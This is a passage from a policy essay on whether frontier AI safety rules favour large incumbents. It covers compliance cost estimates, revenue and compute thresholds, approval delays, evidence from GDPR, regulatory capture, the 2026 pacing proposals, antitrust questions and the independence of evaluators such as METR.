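Revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up can afford, however, because investors pay most of its costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly even without regulation, because training is very expensive and serving each extra customer is cheap. A company that can raise several hundred million dollars to train a model can probably raise another $5 million to test it. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among developers behind the frontier, and the same bill could exclude many of those developers. The harm to competition therefore depends heavily on how many of them the rule covers.

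Compliance may also cost incumbents less in absolute terms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills, finds that the more modest ones, which mirror existing industry practice, have become law while the most demanding have failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also resembles existing practice, closely enough that *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could compare a draft of its safety measures with what leading companies already did voluntarily. An incumbent that already has a testing team pays little extra under such rules, while a newcomer has to build one. This comes close to Salop and Scheffman's standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing. But lawmakers have an innocent reason to copy existing practice, since they know it can be done.

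### What current rules cost

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of the larger cost figures people quote are for high-risk systems, which don't have to involve a frontier model.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier models. It adds up the cost of five extra staff for internal testing at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, a second evaluation in case the model fails the first, and documentation and quality management.

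| Operations used in training | Compliance cost | Investment in the model | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows 33-fold from the first row to the last, but the compliance cost grows by only about 70 per cent. The smallest of these developers therefore pays 19 times as much per euro invested as the largest, though even its compliance cost, at 1.34 per cent of investment, is unlikely to stop a project.

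These figures are for a European Parliament draft, the strictest text then under negotiation, not for the final Act. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules at the time. Its allowance for outside evaluation, about €100,000 for the smallest model, looks low now. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity test. EquiStamp's chief executive said building it responsibly would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

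The investment figures may be too high, because they are based on the developer buying its chips for a single model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs around $100 million. The Future Society's compliance cost would be about 1.5 per cent of that. But Denain and Wu find that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, so the full cost of developing such a model is several times its training cost. By any of these measures, the compliance cost is small for a frontier developer.

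Estimated compliance costs for high-risk systems are higher relative to the size of the firms that pay them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate of at most €100 million to €500 million a year across all providers. The Commission expects costs to be about a third higher if the EU's technical standards aren't ready. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for one system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues, made when the Act was still a proposal, that compliance would cost up to 17 per cent of what a system costs.

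A start-up selling one hiring tool could find $600,000 prohibitive. The Act lets small firms use simpler documentation and quality management, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this relief to somewhat larger companies. It estimated that the simpler documentation would save each of those companies about €2,000 per system, which is trivial if the German figure is roughly correct.

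California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. The closest thing to a cost estimate is for a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, as it stood in June 2025. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even at $300 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $840,000, or 0.17 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million.

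Language models' estimates of working hours are weak evidence. When AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* applied the method to a proposed federal reporting rule, the estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, compared with an official estimate of 333. The RAISE Act at that stage also required outside audits, and Rinehart's estimates of hours don't include the fees for these. SB 53 requires no such audits, because its drafters left out the yearly ones that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have imposed, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has since brought its law closer to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

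### Thresholds

Under SB 53, the firm with revenue of $50 million would avoid nearly all of these costs. Most of the law's duties apply only to a company that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amended RAISE Act has the same two thresholds and also exempts academic research at accredited universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). If compliance cost $5 million and these thresholds applied, no company would pay more than 1 per cent of its revenue. Companies below the thresholds would gain slightly, because only their larger competitors would pay.

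A company close to the $500 million revenue threshold has a reason to stay under it. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million of additional sales to cover a $5 million bill, so a year with revenue of $499 million would be more profitable than one with $520 million. But a company that doubles its sales every year grows from $500 million to $525 million in less than four weeks, so it would be foolish to stop growing to avoid the bill.

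Compute thresholds are easier to avoid because a developer decides in advance how large a training run will be. A developer can also start from another company's model and train it further. *Defending Compute Thresholds* proposes to cover such cases when the additional training uses more than 15 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that much additional training would cost over $15 million. Start-ups that make modest changes to an existing model would remain exempt.

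A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. The Future Society counted at most two companies above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, and Nagrath cites a count of 12 for 2026. Unless lawmakers raise the threshold from time to time, a rule that at first covered only the leading companies will eventually cover companies far behind them.

A capability threshold would match the danger more closely, but developers would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applies, so even exempt developers would pay for some testing. Lawmakers could reduce this cost by requiring a cheap screening test first and the full set only for models that score high on it.

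### Open-weight developers

Open-weight developers may be unable to meet some duties, however much they spend. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, suspend an account, correct a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. An open-weight developer can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

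The Parliament's draft would have caused this problem. It required developers to achieve appropriate levels of safety and "corrigibility" (roughly, how readily people can correct a model) throughout a model's lifecycle, and it expressly included models under open-source licences. A developer could have tested such a model thoroughly before release but could not have controlled what happened to the copies afterwards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. After open-source developers objected, its drafters limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled.

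Reporting duties are less of a problem. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* lists the deadlines in the EU's code, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten days for a death, counted from when the developer learns of the event. An open-weight developer can meet these deadlines, although it will hear of fewer incidents than a company that can see how people use its model.

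Whether a duty that only hosted services can meet, such as continuous monitoring, is protectionist depends on what the model can do. If a model gives substantial help with making biological weapons, a large part of the danger is that nobody can recall its weights after release, so exempting open weights would defeat the purpose of the rule. For a weaker model, regulators could instead require the developer to test it without its safeguards before release. If lawmakers require continuous monitoring where such a test would be enough, they give hosted services an advantage that isn't needed for safety.

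### The cost of waiting

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models require official approval before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring it, under a system based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a very large model. During training, it would agree with the regulator on requirements and on experiments to show that the model meets them. It could release the model only after passing. The paper lists the burden on American innovation among the proposal's main difficulties.

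The cost of a delay grows with a firm's sales, unlike the cost of testing. Suppose the firm with revenue of $10 billion expects a new model to raise its sales by 10 per cent. Each week of delay then costs it about $19 million in sales, so it loses more than the $5 million cost of the tests in less than two days. With the same expected increase, the firm with revenue of $50 million would lose about $96,000 a week. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to reject a new drug under a 1938 law, and 180 days after 1962. A 180-day delay would cost the large firm almost $500 million in sales.

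The leader can also lose its lead if testing delays it more than its followers. If one company finishes a model in January, another finishes a similar one in April, and both wait two months for approval, the first still has three months alone in the market. The lead shrinks if the follower is exempt, gets a quicker review or operates under another country's rules. A shortage of examiners can also shrink it, because if the first model is still in the queue in April, regulators may approve both at about the same time. Axios reports that testers are already struggling to keep up, which makes such a queue plausible.

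When testing or licensing delays a leading company's release, a follower can use the time to improve its own model. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save on experiments by learning from the leaders. They found only suggestive evidence, since MiniMax used a larger share of its computing for final training runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not. ChinaTalk argued that Chinese developers who depend on copying a new model also have to wait until it is released. The delay therefore mainly helps competitors that are close behind and do their own research.

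Medical devices provide good evidence that the first company to seek approval for a new type of product can wait longer than those that follow. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern compared FDA approval times for the first high-risk device of a new type with those for later devices of the same type. The first devices took 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer to approve. By a rough calculation, that delay cost more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but approval became considerably faster once the FDA had published guidelines for that type of device.

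The same could easily happen in AI, because examiners would have no agreed way to test the first model with a new ability. A seven-month delay would also hurt an AI developer more than a device maker, because a model can be out of date within a year. But earlier studies of drugs found that the first entrants had an advantage in approval, so a long wait for pioneers is not inevitable. Stern's result about guidelines suggests that regulators could avoid such delays by publishing the tests and pass marks before the models arrive.

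Delay can also hurt small firms badly, even though they lose fewer sales. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a start-up with one product has to pay its staff out of savings. Stern found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers in new device markets, as one would expect if they can't afford the longer wait.

### Evidence from data protection rules

The closest precedent with measured effects on competition is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited how companies handle personal data since May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and traffic measurement. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded each site's suppliers.

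One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17 per cent. Websites had tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and drop smaller ones. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except that concentration in advertising was still 6.3 per cent higher than before.

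The recovery is hard to interpret. The industry was growing anyway, and Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites that were clearly unaffected, so they put more weight on the change in the first week. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less careful about complying when they noticed. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found almost no change in concentration among the companies that track users of mobile apps. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a single company has the whole market, concentration rose from 0.112 in 2017 to 0.115 in 2020. When the study gave more weight to popular apps, it fell slightly, from 0.071 to 0.067.

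The effect on new apps was much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the entry of new ones. Many of those apps may have been worthless, but NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent. The researchers' survey of 650 German developers found that the law had made development slower and more expensive. They estimate that in the long run the law reduces app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. The study mainly compares periods before and after the law, so other changes in the store around 2018 could explain part of the fall.

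The app study illustrates the risk of rules without a size threshold. The GDPR applies to a single programmer with a free app as well as to Google. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems also apply to firms of any size, despite the relief for small firms, and could cause a similar fall in new products. The study is a poor guide to SB 53, which exempts almost everyone comparable to an app developer.

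The study of websites applies more directly to frontier models because it concerns how businesses choose suppliers. Websites may have kept Google partly because they trusted a large company to comply with the law. Similarly, a bank might prefer an AI model that has passed an official test. A start-up below the threshold would save the cost of testing but have no result to show the bank. Regulators could deal with this by letting exempt developers take the tests voluntarily at a subsidised price.

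Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of European users dropped more suppliers than websites with a large share. They suspect this is because fines under the GDPR depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so a website with few European visitors earned little from them but risked as large a fine as a website with the same revenue and many European visitors. Fines under the AI Act also rise with worldwide turnover, so a foreign developer with few European customers may decide to keep its model out of the EU. The developers with enough European sales to stay, mostly large American companies, would then face less competition.

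## Who asks for safety rules and who writes them

Large developers can bear the fixed cost of testing more easily than small ones, but that doesn't explain why some of them ask for testing. In September 2026 President Trump asked whether executives had ever lobbied for rules that would ruin their own companies. Aditya Sinha, who reports the remark in The New Indian Express, thinks the economist George Stigler answered the question 50 years earlier with his theory that an industry that asks for regulation usually expects to profit from it.

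### Stigler's theory of regulation

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) treats regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians in exchange for votes and campaign money. The industry may want a subsidy, protection from new competitors, restrictions on substitutes for its product or help in fixing prices. It tends to prevail over the public because its gains are concentrated. A rule worth $10 million to each of five companies might cost each of 100 million consumers 50 cents, and hardly anyone will study a bill to save 50 cents.

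Some of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, which brought the railway business, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could compete with the trains. The same load would have damaged the road equally in either case. Across the states, limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, a business that trucks threatened less.

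Stigler also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, an example Townhall now applies to AI. The board controlled entry to the American airline industry for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier. But Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, so an industry can lose protection it wants to keep.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to regulatory capture. His argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how often AI companies have captured a rule.

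### Capture through expertise

In Stigler's account, companies deliberately lobby for the rules they want, and officials know they are being lobbied. Capture through expertise can happen without lobbying. Regulators who cannot judge a technology themselves rely on people who can, most of whom work for the industry, used to work for it or hope to. James Kwak, a legal scholar, called a version of this "cultural capture" in a 2014 study of financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators adopted bankers' views partly because they identified with the bankers, respected their status and knew them socially.

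The remedies differ too. Limits on campaign donations might reduce capture through lobbying but would not help an agency that has no engineers of its own.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts and counted how many mentioned each route of industry influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management. Seven mentioned the high status of industry experts, and seven mentioned the media. The counts reflect which routes experts worry about but don't measure how well each one works.

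The experts were mainly concerned that regulatory capture would leave AI with no rules, weak rules or rules that overemphasised some goals. Having no rules or weak ones harms the public, but it doesn't protect incumbents from start-ups. Much of the concern about capture in AI is therefore not about protectionism.

### From testing to pacing

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The government could block or reverse a model's release, but only if mandatory outside tests found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas, such as biological weapons. His plan includes safeguards against political favouritism. The tests could be run by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic published a legislative proposal along with the essay and promised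 substantial money to support it.

Amodei explains that Anthropic had previously settled for transparency laws because nobody knew enough about the risks to write good tests, and that its new Mythos model had since shown that AI was dangerous in cybersecurity. A follower of Stigler would point out that Anthropic had meanwhile grown from a challenger into a market leader, with more to gain from barriers to entry. Both explanations fit Anthropic's change of position in 2026, but the company's growth can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei had already recommended a testing and auditing regime to the US Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI.

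OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation on 2 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By August the discussion included a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that David Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to be held up waiting for tests while China won the race. He had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" in October 2025.

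On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which goes beyond testing to the speed of development itself. Its plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
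3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei acknowledges that parts of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, quotes a footnote in which he mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The footnote offers mediation as an alternative to a waiver, although Miller (2026) describes it as a request for a waiver in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei also calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily.

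Rival executives supported him within hours. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

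Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes pacing as safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models. The government would have wider powers than under the June proposal. It could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

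Amodei's November essay also addresses product liability, which Townhall had complained in September that he ignored. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that compliance with the new law should not protect a company from being sued. Amodei adds that federal rules should mostly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further. A company seeking protection would normally want the reverse, because a single federal standard that overrides state laws and limits liability is worth a great deal to a large firm.

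### Sacks's reply and antitrust law

Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered "go ahead" to the first essay in a 13 September post that Townhall (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability, so they can slow down without anybody's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He added that slowing down was also good business, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers want predictable models.

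A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit competition, usually by charging more or producing less. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits such agreements when they restrain trade unreasonably. Holland & Knight explain that courts condemn some agreements automatically, including agreements that do nothing but restrict output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others under the "rule of reason". Courts could automatically condemn an agreement by AI companies to develop models more slowly, in which case a safety justification would probably not save it.

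In one case the firm cites, an American society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

Sacks's advice raises a problem under the same law. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing with each other not to. If the two companies really have a duopoly, an agreement between them not to develop a product is close to a textbook violation. Either company may lawfully slow down on its own, but it then has to accept that the other might not do the same.

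Anthropic has tried this on a small scale by postponing the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may make Anthropic's next model safer, but it can't slow Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents, which also makes it harder to argue that only two companies set the frontier.

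An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sacks's reply gives such a company no way to find out whether its rivals would. An antitrust exemption is one way to address this. Another is a law that limits every developer, which needs no exemption because it isn't an agreement among competitors. The choice matters for capture because companies would set the limits themselves under an exemption, whereas Congress or an agency would set them under a statute, after hearing from others too.

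The companies have nonetheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether companies that seek such exemptions are sincere in asking for more safety regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026) are just as critical of the current government, but they also object to the request. Their Washington Monthly piece, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls it a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington.

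Anthropic had earlier made a more modest request, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation current law permits. Another Lawfare article argues that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could provide this without new legislation by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight suggest that companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable. They could then share a test for dangerous behaviour but not agree on a date before which nobody trains the next model. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether cooperation on the pace of releases needs special protection.

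A broad exemption is the part of the 2026 proposals closest to Stigler's theory. Guidance on joint research would be much harder to abuse, because the companies would still compete on when they release their models.

### Who pays the evaluators

Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that METR is independent, saying it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do without human help. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Amodei named METR in September as an example of a suitable evaluator.

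The claim about staff is well supported. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the rules for accountants.

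The claim about investors is partly true. METR refuses money from AI companies but gets substantial free use of their models, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The American Conservative reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy's main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz says that his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding is at most 0.8 per cent of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

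Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, claims that those shares pay for METR through Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving. Protos reports the claim without having checked it. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving denies that the shares went to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, though it lists private investments only by category. The link is unproven, but a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares has an interest in Anthropic's success, and an evaluator that depends on the same donor has a reason not to harm the company.

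Some of the other claims are wrong or exaggerated. Townhall writes that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's May 2021 announcement named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant. Hot Air describes the safety organisations as "directly controlled" by Anthropic, its investors, its founders and their associates. Shared donors and friendships are evidence of influence, but control would require something like the power to appoint METR's directors. The American Conservative also says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If this is right, the evaluator would receive $200 million a year from the company it evaluates, a plainer conflict of interest than anything alleged about METR. But the figure needs to be confirmed by a contract or a company statement, because such a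 large payment to a consulting firm could also cover other work.

Karpf thinks the arrangement would fail even with better evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks, but Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator working at Anthropic with the same skills for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

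Good experimental evidence shows that it matters who pays an auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

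Pollution is easier to measure than the alignment of an AI model, so repeat measurements would work less well in AI. But a government could copy the rest of the Gujarat reform by passing a law that charges each frontier developer a fee, pays evaluators from the common fund and lets a public agency assign them to developers. Amodei's June proposal would allow this, since it leaves open who selects and pays the private testers. It would also allow developers to select and pay their own testers, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

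Anthropic currently gives METR considerable freedom, though less than an employee has. In October the company gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish their findings without its approval, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but Anthropic can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says Anthropic has the authority to require these removals. The blogger thezvi, who supports embedded evaluators, says that to protect their intellectual property, leading companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

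Karpf's criticism that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself applies better to this voluntary arrangement than to his proposals for legislation. In September, Amodei called for governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But he cannot provide a public body that has the staff to do the job. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months and still struggles to hire enough researchers. A new agency paying government salaries would have even more trouble, and would probably recruit from METR and the companies.

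### The White House accord

The US government has so far left much of this work to the industry. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, and neither did Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

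The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of oversight. Each must monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026) sums up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

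Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Instead, the participating companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Six incumbents could therefore write the standards that a future law applies to everyone else, including foreign developers who had no part in the discussions.

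In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety practices such as evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The practices may still be useful, but a regulator who starts from an existing test tends to check whether companies pass it and may forget to consider whether it was the right test. The paper analyses how companies can use the practices this way but does not estimate how often doing so has changed a law.

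Standards written by competitors have excluded rivals before. In 1980 an American association that publishes the model electrical code considered approving plastic conduit, a cheaper alternative to the steel pipes that protect wiring in buildings. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had raised doubts about the safety of plastic in a fire, and may have believed some of them. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law for packing the vote.

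The six signatories would find it harder to unite against a common rival, because they compete in different ways. Nvidia profits when more companies train models. Meta releases open models, and Townhall names it as the competitor most exposed to the rules Anthropic wants. Some signatories would therefore oppose a standard that open-weight developers couldn't meet. They have a stronger common interest in standards that all six already meet, which would cost them little and might not make anyone much safer.

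### Companies that oppose safety rules

Most large AI companies have spent more effort opposing safety rules than supporting them, which is not what we would expect if they saw the rules mainly as a barrier against start-ups. OpenAI wrote a letter against California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain, according to the AI Now Institute. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce supported it in a letter on behalf of hundreds of businesses. Around the same time, OpenAI proposed that any federal requirements should be voluntary, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025).

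Campaign spending shows the same pattern. In August 2025, Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI a year after helping to launch the fund.

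Opponents of heavier oversight have had some success. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, and quotes Politico calling the change the industry's latest victory against heavier oversight. But the administration still restricted several models in the following two months. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay one. These restrictions make it unlikely that either company had captured its regulator.

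This record rules out the claim that incumbents as a group want strict safety rules as protection. It doesn't rule out that motive for Anthropic, whose interests differ from Meta's or an investor's, or show that the industry lacks influence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. A company can weaken rules while supporting regulation. Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition, where several technology companies moved from resisting regulation to supporting mild versions of it. With Microsoft's support, Washington State passed a law that provided for optional audits, while many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology.

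The accord looks more like Washington's law than like Stigler's truck limits. Amodei's November proposal is harder to classify. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that rules aimed only at laboratories with large legal teams would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. But such rules wouldn't apply to Argil unless it trained a frontier model, and one of them would slow the leaders most. Amodei wants a newly trained model to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself for models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety research. If the law had the same scope and a leading company trained a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of this work for about half of that time. A follower whose model didn't advance the frontier could use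 it for this work immediately, and would catch up a little.

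## Whom export controls on chips and models protect

Amodei's proposed 90-day wait would slow Anthropic's own research, but the chip controls he also supports burden other companies. The controls could benefit American developers by leaving their Chinese competitors short of chips and by reducing competition to buy those chips.

### How the controls work

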